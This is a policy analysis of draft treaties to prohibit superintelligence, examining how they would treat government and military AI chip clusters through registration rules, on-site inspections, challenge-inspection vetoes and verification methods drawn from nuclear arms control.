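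The draft on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website has less strict rules. States would report planned training runs to a new International Superintelligence Agency, whose council would have 15 members. A run could go ahead if the agency neither responded nor asked for more time within 30 days. The agency would not share information about a run unless it found a violation. In the November draft, the council initially consists of the United States and China, and the CTB shares information about declared runs with both. This lets the two rivals check each other without relying on an agency's assurances, but Arden's army would have to reveal its work to two foreign governments.

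The CTB could authorize exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considers safe. That last category might cover a military project, though either council member could veto it. An exception would apply only to training, so the ministry would still have to declare its chips.

### Where the sixteen-chip line comes from

States must declare covered chip clusters, which Article II defines as sets of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers total more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they are networked to work on the same jobs. The definition doesn't depend on who owns the chips.

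The size limit reflects how much training someone could do on undeclared chips. An H100 has a rated speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. It is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which Scher and colleagues assume a developer would use, but they also assume that the chips achieve only half their peak speed. These two factors cancel out:

- 16 × 989 trillion ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second;
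- 10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days;
- 10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 63 million seconds, or two years.

Scher and colleagues accept a week of unreported training because models trained with 10^22 FLOP have so far seemed harmless, and they consider an illegal run impractical if it would take two years.

The calculation leaves out the ban on post-training with more than 10^23 FLOP, an amount that sixteen H100s, or two servers, would reach in 73 days. By Scher and colleagues' count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and they expect many of these to be freely available for download. A ministry could download one and train it past the limit on two servers that it never had to declare. This would violate Article IV, but the declarations would not help anyone notice.

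The limit is also meant to spare hobbyists. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, more than almost any individual would spend, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. A lower limit would also be harder to enforce, because small clusters are hard for the authorities to find. Neither reason applies to government-owned chips, which don't belong to hobbyists and which governments should be able to find. An agreement could reasonably require governments to declare all their AI chips while keeping the sixteen-chip allowance for private owners.

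Without such a rule, a military could lawfully keep many chips undeclared. Suppose Arden's navy already has fifteen H100s on each of its 200 ships when the agreement takes effect. No ship carries a covered cluster. If the navy moved all 3,000 chips into one building, Arden would have to declare them as a cluster, but they could reach 10^24 FLOP in four days. Article V forbids splitting up a cluster to avoid declaring it, but that wouldn't apply if the navy had ordinary reasons for spreading out its chips. The navy would at least find it hard to add more, because Article VI requires inspectors to track new chips from the factory until someone installs them in a declared cluster.

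The right limit could also fall quickly. The computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability has dropped by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and below two after another to give the same protection. Scher and colleagues want to slow this trend by restricting research. They also let the CTB's director change the limit immediately for thirty days, after which the council must approve the change. They mention eight chips as a possible lower limit. According to the website draft, the book describes that number as clearly safe.

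### What goes into the register

Under Article V, a party has 120 days from the agreement's entry into force to find all its covered clusters and place them in facilities declared to the CTB. By the same deadline, it must file a register of the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers (where available) and interconnects (the links between chips). It must update the register at least every 90 days. Article V specifies several details that Miotti's reporting clause leaves open, including the minimum size, the deadline and who receives the report.

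The interconnects matter because training a model requires much faster links between chips than running one does. If Arden's register showed a thousand chips with slow links, other parties could infer that the site was probably running existing models. Fast links would suggest that it could also train new ones. The register would therefore reveal something about what a ministry's chips can do, as well as how many it has.

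One draft requires a party to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, even within its own territory, and the CTB must approve the move. In an emergency, the party can move them first and report as soon as practicable. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft requires only that the agency have a chance to observe a transfer, which an army would find easier to accept. Both drafts treat broken chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, so a ministry couldn't account for missing chips by claiming that it had scrapped them.

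Article V also affects where a government can keep its clusters. Inspectors must be able to reach them, perhaps within 12 hours' travel of an airport with scheduled international flights, and a party may not spread them over more sites than inspectors can monitor. Owners keep their property, and large data centers can usually stay where they are, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger facility and use it remotely. For a company, this would be much like renting from a cloud provider. If an army had to move 24 chips from a remote base, it could no longer use them when its network connection failed, and it presumably kept them at the base partly to avoid that problem.

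The precedents Scher and colleagues cite for the register concern government property. The parties to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 gave each other lists of their capital ships. Under START I, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange the coordinates and site diagrams of their declared strategic weapons. But a few servers in a basement are much harder to see than warships or missile silos.

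The 120-day deadline doesn't match the timetable in Appendix D, which describes how authorities would find existing chips. The table gives the appendix's figures for training time and registration.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
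| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

Article V makes no allowance for this longer search. If Arden's register still omitted a 99-chip army cluster on day 121, Arden would be in breach. But other parties working from the appendix might not find the omission suspicious for another year and a half, and the cluster could reach 10^24 FLOP in under four months. The longer search makes sense for private owners, some of whom won't know about the rules or will try to avoid them. Arden can ask its own army what it has, so it doesn't need two years. Negotiators could keep the 120-day deadline for government-owned compute and give states longer to find privately owned compute.

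Chip owners would first report to a domestic authority. Appendix D applies this duty to "individuals and organizations", which presumably include ministries. The authority might not have the security clearance to question Arden's intelligence service, but Arden would still have to give the CTB a complete register. Under general treaty law, a state can't use its own legislation as an excuse for failing to carry out a treaty.

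### What Article V covers by implication

Article V requires each party to ensure that all covered chip clusters "within their jurisdiction" are in declared facilities. It neither mentions government owners nor exempts them, so it covers clusters on a state's own territory that belong to its army, intelligence services or research laboratories. Of Arden's four data centers, the ministry site, the leased site and the telecom site would go on its register.

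That conclusion is an inference, but other parts of the draft strongly support it. Article II gives "every supercomputer" as an example of a covered cluster, and governments own many of the world's largest supercomputers, including those the United States uses to simulate nuclear weapons. Article VII allows lighter inspection of sites that are sensitive for national security, which implies that states must declare them. In Appendix D, Scher and colleagues expect sales records to help inspectors find chips in classified government programs.

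A government could still dispute the supercomputer example, because a covered cluster consists of AI chips and some supercomputers use only ordinary processors. The definition of AI chips may include other hardware that could be repurposed for AI, but an annex that has yet to be written would have to set the limit. The commentary and appendices contain some of the best evidence of the drafters' intentions, but they would not be part of a signed agreement. Adding "including clusters that the Party itself owns or operates" to Article V would remove most of the doubt.

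Article V refers only to "jurisdiction", not "jurisdiction or control", which leaves a gap for chips abroad. Arden would not have to register its overseas site in Belmar, and if Belmar stayed out of the agreement, neither country would. Article IV is broader because it covers training runs by "the Party" without specifying where they take place. Arden would therefore have to report a large run at the site even though it had never declared the chips there.

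Other rules narrow this gap. Parties may not transfer AI chips to a state outside the agreement without the CTB's authorization, which the CTB would normally refuse. If Belmar stayed out, Arden would therefore struggle to send it new chips, but chips already in Belmar would remain unregistered.

The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft has the same gap. Its wording is slightly firmer, because a party "shall ensure" that its clusters are in declared facilities, while in the November draft a party "ensures" it. Treaty lawyers generally read "shall" as binding, and governments often avoid the word in documents they don't consider binding. The change probably makes no difference, because Article I of the November draft refers to the agreement's "obligations". But Article IV of that draft still uses "shall report", so a ministry that wanted to keep its chips secret might argue that the drafters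 deliberately chose the weaker verb in Article V.

Later publications have not changed these terms. The proceedings of the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI include the paper by Scher and colleagues without its appendices, and refer readers elsewhere for the agreement itself. The paper's main text mentions a prohibition on more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, and MIRI's May 2026 summary describes consolidation and oversight under Article V, but both leave out the register. Neither mentions government-owned clusters when it explains the 16-chip rule, so someone who reads only the summary could easily think the rule was written for companies.

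### The reasons for leaving nobody out

Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence built by anyone would threaten everyone, and that it must never be built. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the ban elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. On this view, one exempt military project could defeat the agreement.

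How much this persuades a government depends on how likely it thinks the catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues think even a 10% chance of extinction justifies the agreement. A defence minister who put the risk at one in ten thousand might reasonably decide that keeping military secrets matters more. Scher and colleagues accept that governments aren't yet worried enough to sign, so the draft is meant for a time when their leaders have changed their minds.

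The draft rejects voluntary registration because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. Government-owned chips would probably attract the most suspicion, since a state can keep outsiders away from a military base more easily than from a company's data center. States could still make false declarations under a compulsory system, but an undeclared cluster would clearly violate the treaty.

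Scher and colleagues argue that the danger from unmonitored chips depends on their absolute number, not their share of the total. They are responding to critics who would monitor only newly made chips because these will soon outnumber the old ones. An army that hid 10,000 H100s would be hiding only about 0.05% of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI counted, yet it could reach 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours. Doubling the world's stock would halve the hidden share without changing that time.

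This argument is convincing for a stockpile of that size, but less so for a cluster of 17 chips, which would need almost two years. Very small clusters matter mainly because an army could combine them or better methods might make them more dangerous. Drafters could therefore let governments report small clusters in less detail, perhaps as a total for each service, without losing much.

Inspectors also need the register to find the chips, because with current technology they need physical access to check what chips are doing. Tracking software wouldn't solve this, because owners could decline to install it. Scher and colleagues think that secure monitoring built into the chips might eventually allow chips to be supervised without gathering them in declared facilities. They expect this to take years, and existing chips would need to be modified or replaced.

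Finally, acting early may make declarations easier. Scher and colleagues think that large, secret, state-run AI facilities probably don't exist yet, but that governments may build them once they understand what superintelligence would mean for their power. They advise governments not to build covert data centers now, because such sites would make an agreement harder to reach. If their guess is right, governments have relatively little to declare today, but an army that had spent billions on a secret site would find registering it much more embarrassing.

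A strong military objection is that a register of AI data centers would also be a list of targets. The agreement lets parties attack facilities that are developing superintelligence as a last resort, and the commentary counts it as an advantage that consolidated chips would be easier for them to disable. The countries that exchanged missile coordinates under START I accepted a similar danger, but they also had submarines that their rivals couldn't find, while a state that declared all its AI chips would have no hidden reserve. Large data centers are hard to hide anyway, so the register would mainly help an enemy find the smaller ones.

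The withdrawal rules give a ministry another reason to hide chips. A state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, within that time, send its covered clusters out of the country or permanently disable them. Without this rule, a state could join, build up its stock under the agreement's protection and then leave with everything it needed to race ahead. But Arden's army would know that it could lose any registered chips if a later government withdrew, so it might be tempted to keep some off the register from the start.

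### Starting with limited declarations

The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft mentions that governments might prefer to take smaller steps first, but advises against this on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand. Appendix C of the November draft is more open to this and describes a staged path that begins with the United States and China, though Scher and colleagues present it as hypothetical and do not recommend it.

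In the first stage, the two countries' leaders would issue a joint declaration on responsible AI that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Both would start tracking AI hardware, chips and research, and make "limited declarations" of what they found. The appendix doesn't specify what those declarations would contain, so a government could cover its companies and leave out its military.

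In the second stage, the two governments would exchange confidential annual reports on "high-consequence AI systems". These would describe each system's purpose, capabilities and hardware, and the locations and capacities of data centers, but would not include the trained models or the algorithms. The two governments would also warn each other before large training runs. Other countries would begin by voluntarily disclosing only how many data centers and large models they had above an agreed size.

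Through this exchange, China could learn for the first time where the Pentagon keeps some of its AI chips. But the reports would be organized around important AI systems, and each government would presumably decide which of its systems qualified. A military site full of idle chips, or one running thousands of copies of an ordinary model, might never be reported. Article V avoids this problem by counting chips regardless of how they are used. MIRI's summary describes the second stage more loosely, as periodic disclosures about the capabilities and hardware of high-consequence systems in each country, and doesn't mention data center locations.

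Negotiations on binding limits would begin in the third stage, while the two countries tested ways to verify how chips are used. The full agreement, with its register, would take effect only in the fourth. Scher and colleagues point out that arms control has usually developed in similar steps. A government that had already disclosed some locations in confidence might also find a complete register less alarming. But the appendix sets no dates. If the early stages took several years, governments could use that time to build the secret facilities that Scher and colleagues think don't yet exist. The partial declarations would then misrepresent each side's stock just as trust was starting to build. Declaring a total for military and intelligence chips from the first stage onward would reduce that risk.

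## How the superintelligence-prohibition drafts treat military and intelligence sites

Once Arden registers its defence ministry's data center, Article VII of MIRI's November draft opens the site to "continuous on-site verification of total chip usage". The draft's concession to national security affects only how inspectors work. The ministry must still declare the site and its chips like any other owner.

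### Inspection at a declared military site

The Coalition Technical Body (CTB) chooses the methods. It could send inspectors, install tamper-proof cameras, or measure the site's power use, heat and network traffic. It could also ask the ministry to list the jobs its chips run, then have some of those jobs rerun to check the list. Another option is a mechanism on the chips that lets the agreement's Executive Council switch them off remotely if nobody can verify compliance. Few armies would welcome this mechanism, because an enemy who broke into the system could switch off their computers during a war.

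If the CTB concludes that its methods can't adequately verify what the chips are doing, the ministry must turn them off. Inspectors or another approved method must then keep confirming that the chips stay off. Article VII makes no exception for armed forces, so a military that refused all monitoring could keep its chips but not use them.

The concession in paragraph 5 is that the CTB varies its methods according to how likely a site is to do AI work and how sensitive it is for national security. More sensitive sites "might have" more automated checks, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security rules for those who enter. The CTB decides which sites get this treatment, so Arden can't obtain it just by calling a building secret. The text doesn't specify which criterion should count for more when the two conflict, as they would for a highly sensitive military cluster whose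 fast links between chips make it well suited to training.

In their commentary, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, even at large data centers that have nothing to do with AI. They think someone must still verify that no dangerous AI work is happening at these sites. Council members would work with the agencies, through the CTB, to get the necessary information while protecting the agencies' secrets. Scher and colleagues also warn that different rules for different sites might make the agreement less viable if people see the rules as unfair.

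Some methods suit secret sites fairly well. The CTB may restrict the precision of the numbers that chips work with, to distinguish AI from other computing. Nuclear weapons simulations mostly need 64-bit numbers, but AI training doesn't. A laboratory that accepted a limit on low-precision arithmetic could therefore keep running its simulations and show that it wasn't training AI, without letting anyone read its code.

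If a ministry only runs existing models, the CTB could slow the connections between its groups of chips to hinder training. Scher (2025) explains the reasoning in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the draft. In a common training method, each group of chips processes different data, and the groups exchange model updates after every step. Slow connections make this method very inefficient but hardly affect running a finished model. Scher describes this research as early-stage and notes that better methods of training across distant chips could make the limit ineffective.

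Rerunning jobs would be harder for an army to accept, because it would have to share its code and data with someone else. The draft on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website calls for rerunning them at the international agency's facility. The November draft doesn't specify a place, so a ministry could perhaps insist on hosting the reruns itself.

### How much lighter the inspection could be

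The concession may not help armies much in the agreement's early years. Scher and colleagues expect that chips will need continuous on-site monitoring or have to stay off until secure remote monitoring exists. They cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that could withstand secret cheating by a government, and adding them to existing chips might take another year or two. An army that insisted on automated checks could therefore lose the use of its chips for several years, unless the CTB accepted weaker evidence from armies than from companies.

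Arms control offers a precedent for monitoring a site from outside. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, inspectors could monitor the perimeter of former missile factories and weigh, or sometimes x-ray, vehicles that left, but they could not go inside. Scher and colleagues think similar monitoring of a data center would give some clues about what it was being used for. But they expect that reasonable assurance would require some combination of the methods in Article VII, including cameras, on-chip mechanisms and on-site inspectors. A trained model on a storage drive is also much easier to carry out unnoticed than a missile.

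Paragraph 5 doesn't relax the rules for training, so American and Chinese inspectors would still have to approve a ministry's larger training runs on site. The lighter inspections would mostly help sites that run existing models or do no AI work.

Article X gives militaries another reason to care about what inspectors collect, because it requires the CTB to give the United States and China everything it receives, including monitoring data and inspection results, without filtering. If the CTB's cameras recorded something at an American military site, China would get the recording. Automated checks that collect very little would protect the Pentagon better than a promise of confidentiality. Arden has no matching right to see the CTB's data on either country's military.

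Article III also gives each council member a veto over the CTB's decisions. China could veto an arrangement it considered too lenient towards the Pentagon, and the United States could veto one it considered too intrusive. On a literal reading, the United States could also veto a finding that one of its own military sites must shut down. Scher and colleagues don't discuss that possibility, and a court or a negotiator might read the articles differently. Arden would have no veto over how the CTB treated its own sites or anyone else's.

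### Short-notice inspections

Article X provides challenge inspections for data centers that a government has left off the register, since none of these methods helps with those. A party can request an inspection if there is credible information about dangerous AI activities, and the council can propose one after the CTB has analysed the evidence. The council must approve each inspection by consensus.

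The state where the site is located must then let inspectors in within 24 hours. During that time other parties may watch the site, and officials from a party may search people and vehicles leaving it. These precautions are sensible because a few lorries could empty a small data center overnight. However, they begin only when the council calls the inspection. A council member would learn of a request against itself before then and could start moving servers while the council was still discussing it.

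Both the inspected party and the party that requested the inspection must approve the inspectors. The CTB works with the parties to keep lists of approved inspectors, which should make it harder for a state to stall by objecting at the last minute. The draft doesn't specify what happens if a state rejects all of them.

Inspectors may carry out at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any party's territory, however many data centers it has. Because the limit applies by territory, inspecting an American data center on a base in Belmar would count towards Belmar's 20. Belmar would also have to provide access, even if American soldiers controlled the gate.

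These deadlines are short by diplomatic standards but long compared with a training run. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a hidden site with 5,000 H100s could reach the 10^24 FLOP cap in 56 hours. A government that first asked for an explanation under Article XI, which covers disputes, might have to wait five days for an answer. Inspectors could still prove the data center existed but might well arrive too late to stop the run.

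### One suspected site in three countries

Suppose satellite images and sales records suggest that this site belongs to the United States military, and China requests an inspection. The council must approve the inspection by consensus, and the two countries are its only initial members, so the United States can block it.

If the site is in China, the United States makes the request and China can refuse in the same way.

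Now suppose the site is in Arden and Belmar requests the inspection. If the United States and China both approve, Arden must open the site within 24 hours. The council may invite other parties to join its debates, but they can't vote. Arden's best chance of stopping the inspection would be to have a council member block it, as the United States could if Arden were its ally.

Arden could avoid this procedure by staying out of the agreement, though it would then have trouble buying chips. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could still deter and detect dangerous development in countries outside it.

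The text appears to let the United States and China each block an inspection of their own sites, but this is an inference. No article requires a council member to step aside when it is the suspect, and Scher and colleagues' commentary doesn't discuss the case. MIRI's summary describes the council as a possible "neutral arbitrator" in disputes, which is hard to reconcile with a two-member council when one member is the accused.

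Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote. Under the same rule, a council of two would have nobody left to vote, so either power could send inspectors to the other's bases up to 20 times a year. This would make the agreement much easier to trust, but it would be harder to get both powers to sign it. Such an arrangement is conceivable, because the United States and the Soviet Union's successors went through hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years of START I, though mostly at sites they had declared.

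Scher and colleagues defend the council in general by saying that it reflects geopolitical realities. They argue that no agreement would work without both the United States and China, and that the draft tries to reassure each country while taking away as little of its autonomy as possible. This argument is reasonable for those two powers. Nobody could force inspectors into an American or Chinese military base anyway, and the other side would at least learn something from a refusal.

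The argument is less convincing for other countries. In his talk, Scher worried that the United States and China might both "siphon a bit off to the side" and start secret projects. If both had something to hide, they might not want to press for inspections, and under the November draft no other country could force inspections. Adding members to the council, which Scher and colleagues think may happen, wouldn't solve this, because under a consensus rule each new member could also block inspections of its own sites.

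The earlier draft on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website differs most on this point. It has the same deadline for access and the same limit of 20 inspections, but its council is larger and decides by majority.

| | November draft | Website draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council | The United States and China at first | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members |
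| Approving a challenge inspection | Consensus | Majority |
| Changing the limit of 20 a year | Consensus | Majority |
| Who carries out the inspection | Inspectors whom both sides approve | Agency officials whom both sides approve |
| Lighter inspection of sensitive sites | Possible, with examples of what might change | Possible, with no examples |
| Switching chips off remotely | Listed as a possible method | Not listed |
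| Special access to information for the United States and China | Everything the CTB receives or generates | None |

Under the website draft, the United States would have one of 15 votes on whether to inspect its own military site. The permanent members of the Security Council have guaranteed seats but no veto, so eight votes would be enough to send inspectors in. The United States could still object to individual inspectors. This version treats Arden and the great powers much more equally, so Washington and Beijing would probably find it much harder to accept.

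### What a refusal leaves

If the United States refused an inspection under the November draft, China could continue investigating on its own. Article X commits both countries to running their own verification efforts, using their intelligence services and everything the CTB sends them. Scher and colleagues believe that both will insist on this and that it gives the agreement a second safeguard. China could, for example, compare chip sales records with the American register and present any discrepancies to other governments.

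Every party also promises not to interfere with other parties' national technical means or deliberately hide things from them. Scher and colleagues took this wording from the 1972 treaty on anti-missile defences, but their definition of national technical means includes "cyber" capabilities. Under a literal reading, the Pentagon might break the agreement by fixing a security flaw that Chinese intelligence was using to watch a data center. It could reply that the promise only protects methods consistent with international law, but governments disagree about what that law allows in cyberspace. Drafters could avoid the argument by stating that ordinary computer security isn't interference.

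Scher and colleagues concede that outsiders may be unable to gather intelligence inside military facilities, so their draft relies partly on whistleblowers. It protects employees, contractors and public officials who report hidden chips or undeclared data centers in good faith, along with relatives endangered by the report. Governments may not dismiss, prosecute or imprison them for reporting, and other parties to the treaty must offer them asylum. Secrecy clauses in their contracts would not apply to these reports.

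This protects an engineer at a hidden army site in Arden far better than Miotti's treaty does, which leaves protection largely to the engineer's own government. Arden would violate the agreement if it put the engineer on trial. The offer of asylum also has some precedent in a 1949 American law that lets up to a hundred defectors a year settle in the United States with their families, if this serves national security or intelligence work.

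An American or Chinese whistleblower would be harder to protect. The CTB must protect the person's identity, but it must also share all the information it receives with both governments. The rule on identity is more specific, so the CTB could presumably remove the name, but the accused government would still receive the rest of the report. If only a dozen people knew about the site, that government might still be able to identify the whistleblower. The draft could fix this by exempting whistleblowers' reports from the duty to share.

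### Force as a last resort

Article XII lets any party take "Protective Actions" against a state that is developing superintelligence or is about to. Except in emergencies, the acting party should first try measures such as sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those fail, it may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. It must publicly explain what it is attacking and under what conditions it will stop. It may not use the danger as an excuse to take territory or overthrow a government. Other parties promise not to retaliate against actions that follow these rules.

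The council doesn't have to approve an attack in advance, so blocking an inspection would not protect the United States from a Chinese Protective Action.

Under the draft, a country needs credible evidence of work aimed at superintelligence to justify an attack, and finding an undeclared data center is not enough by itself. An unauthorized run above the training limits would count as such work, but hiding chips only breaks the registration rules. If China discovered an unregistered Pentagon site and the United States vetoed an inspection that could show what the chips were doing, China would still have no clear right to attack. A frightened Chinese government might treat the veto as evidence of such work, and the draft doesn't specify whether it may. The United States therefore has a good reason not to veto an inspection if the site is harmless.

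The council reviews each action afterwards and can impose penalties if the action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted. Because the council decides by consensus, the United States and China could presumably each block a finding against themselves, but Arden couldn't. The website draft has nearly the same Article XII, but its council would decide by majority and report to a conference of all the parties.

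Scher and colleagues spell out the right to use force because they think clear threats deter better and written rules can limit abuse. Abecassis, a co-author of the draft, describes a "defensive military coalition" as a key way of thinking about the agreement. The commentary cites as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear program, the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran in June 2025, and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. An attack on a military data center in the United States or China could start a nuclear war, so the threat of force is much more credible against Arden than against either of them, even though American and Chinese developers are closer to building superintelligence.

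## Whether a state's account of its own chips can be checked

A state that declares its military data centers reveals a secret, and the list it receives from another state in return may be false. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how well each state can check the other's list. Mauricio Baker looked for an answer in nuclear arms control, where international inspectors have more than fifty years of experience with property that governments would prefer to keep secret.

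Under his hypothetical agreement, which he uses to show what is possible, not to propose a policy, each state keeps an international organization informed about its AI chips and the machines that make them. Chips suited to data centers may be kept only in factories, data centers, storage, or facilities that destroy old chips, except while briefly in transit between these places. The obligations contain no exception for armed forces. Inspectors check the sites that states have declared and look for sites they should have declared but did not.

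### Checking the sites on the list

At a declared site, inspectors who check a random sample of chips don't need to see many. Suppose Arden's ministry lists 50,000 chips but has secretly moved 5,000 of them somewhere else. Each pick has a one in ten chance of landing on a missing chip, so 22 picks give a 90% chance of finding at least one. If only 500 are missing, inspectors need 230 picks. In general, the number of picks is

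n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

where p is the chance of detection that inspectors want, M is the number of missing chips and N is the number on the list. Baker multiplies this by the number of rounds a year to estimate what inspections would cost. For a worldwide list of 20.2 million chips, the number of frontier chips that Epoch AI counted, one round of about 4,650 picks would have a 90% chance of showing that something was wrong if 10,000 were missing. That is a manageable amount of work. By Baker's count, the IAEA checks about 25,000 seals a year on nuclear equipment and material.

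But his cost estimate is too optimistic for a treaty as strict as MIRI's. He assumes that a serious violation takes at least 10,000 chips running for a year. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, those chips would perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, 300 times the cap in their draft. To notice 1,000 missing chips, inspectors would need ten times as many picks and would have to visit far more sites.

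An exemption for the ministry would also weaken this check everywhere else in Arden. If inspectors ask the telecom firm for a chip that isn't there, Arden can answer that the chip went to the ministry last week. Baker's remedy for claims that a chip has moved is to make each site keep chips for a minimum period before shipping them on, so that inspectors can follow a chip to its next address and look for it there. They can't do that if the next address is exempt, so Arden could explain any number of missing chips by saying they went to the ministry.

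Even a perfect count shows only where the chips are. Under the MIRI draft, a party updates its register at least every 90 days, and 10,000 H100s could complete about 77 training runs of 10^24 FLOP between two updates without moving an inch. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which Baker wrote with four colleagues in 2025, therefore divides the problem into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that

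- the work a state reports is the work its chips did;
- that work followed the rules;
- the known data centers did no other large jobs;
- there are no unknown data centers.

A government that wants to cheat will exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst, so the whole system is only about as good as its weakest part. A treaty that exempts military sites gives up on the last task, and spending more on the other three wouldn't make up for that.

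### Looking for sites that aren't on the list

One way to rule out secret data centers is to track every chip from the factory onward. Baker suggests monitoring how many chips a factory makes, what it buys and what it ships, and watching old chips being destroyed. Wasil and colleagues add that inspectors could estimate a plant's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. The other way is to look for the data centers, using satellites, records of equipment purchases, informants and challenge inspections. Baker counts at least five layers of defence against a serious attempt to use many chips at undeclared sites, and tentatively considers the system highly reliable.

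His own history of nuclear inspections gives some reason to discount that. He found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities that the inspections failed to reveal while under those safeguards. Part of Iraq's program was in buildings next to ones that inspectors visited. Negotiators had not designed the system to find secret sites, partly because they assumed intelligence agencies would do it.

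These were all government programs, so they are better evidence of how a defence ministry would behave than of how a company would. Governments that wanted to cheat built undeclared facilities elsewhere and left the declared material alone. An AI treaty that counted declared chips carefully but had no good way to search for undeclared ones would encourage the same behaviour.

The IAEA's newer agreements, called Additional Protocols, give inspectors more access to places that a state hasn't declared. They have had no known major failure, but Baker calls them nearly untested against secret facilities. They are also slow. For 2021, the agency reported that it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with such protocols had undeclared nuclear material or activities. Inspectors can tolerate some delay with a nuclear program because it usually takes years, but a training run may be over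 in a day.

Nuclear inspectors have also depended heavily on national intelligence agencies. The IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities in four states. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it acted mainly or entirely on tips from these agencies, and in Iraq it had special powers after the country's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. An AI agency would presumably need intelligence agencies' help too.

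*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that countries with weak intelligence services could rely on the United States to catch China cheating, and on China to catch the United States. That seems sensible when the suspect is one of those two powers, since each has a strong interest in exposing the other. It works less well if Belmar suspects Arden, which may be an ally of one power and of little concern to the other.

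The 2025 study also gives a more pessimistic assessment of searching for buildings than Baker's earlier work. It treats satellite images and inspections of suspected sites only as supplements, because a determined state could evade both. It relies more on tracking chips and on information from the people who work with them. Whistleblower programs, interviews and espionage need little new technology, and large AI projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini.

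A military program would probably be harder to expose in this way. The study warns that a state could limit a violation to a small group of vetted and closely watched people, which armies already know how to do. It also predicts that a violation will require fewer people as AI takes over more of the work. But someone still has to build and maintain the data center, and those workers may know enough to raise an alarm.

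Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that, without a rival's help, a state can see the broad outline of the rival's program, such as its investments in chips and power supply, but can't reliably learn what the chips are computing. Belmar might therefore see by satellite that Arden had built something large, but it would need Arden's cooperation to find out whether Arden was breaking the treaty.

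### How large a site has to be before someone finds it

Scher and colleagues' rough estimates are that a site with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one with about 10,000. They consider it unclear whether anyone would find a site with 1,000, and difficult to find one with fewer than 100.

Koopmanschap and Barten used public evidence to study the question in more detail. They compared the methods drafters have proposed and asked at what size each stops working. The table shows their findings beside those estimates. The last column gives the number of 10^24 FLOP training runs a site could complete in a year.

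| H100-equivalents | Scher and colleagues | Koopmanschap and Barten, if nobody is hiding the site | Runs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Hard to hide | Detectable | 3,100 |
| 10,000 | Intelligence services can probably find it | Mostly detectable | 310 |
| 1,000 | Unclear | Much harder to detect | 31 |
| 100 | Difficult to find | Looks ordinary from outside | 3 |

The two agree fairly well, but there is little evidence at 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a single test of a program that looks for data centers in satellite images. The program found every facility that used more than 10 megawatts, about what 10,000 H100s need, and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten note that intelligence agencies may be able to do better than open research.

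They also looked briefly at sites a state is trying to hide, which is the more relevant case for a secret army program. They can't rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. Scher and colleagues are more confident about detecting sites with 10,000 chips, perhaps because they are counting on secret sources that nobody outside an intelligence service can assess. I would not put much weight on either estimate, and a treaty should not depend on either being right.

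At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 H100s reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours and 1,000 reach it in about 12 days. A site with 1,000 H100s, which intelligence services might not find, could therefore break the cap 31 times in a year.

Several of the search methods also work better against companies than against governments. Aircraft can take much sharper pictures than satellites, but they need permission to enter a country's airspace. Electricity records can reveal a large, steady load, but only if the power company shares them. Arden's government can provide both the permission and the records when looking for an illegal data center run by a private firm, but if Belmar suspects Arden's own army of running one, it has to ask Arden for them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that states are the most likely owners of large hidden sites and can refuse overflights.

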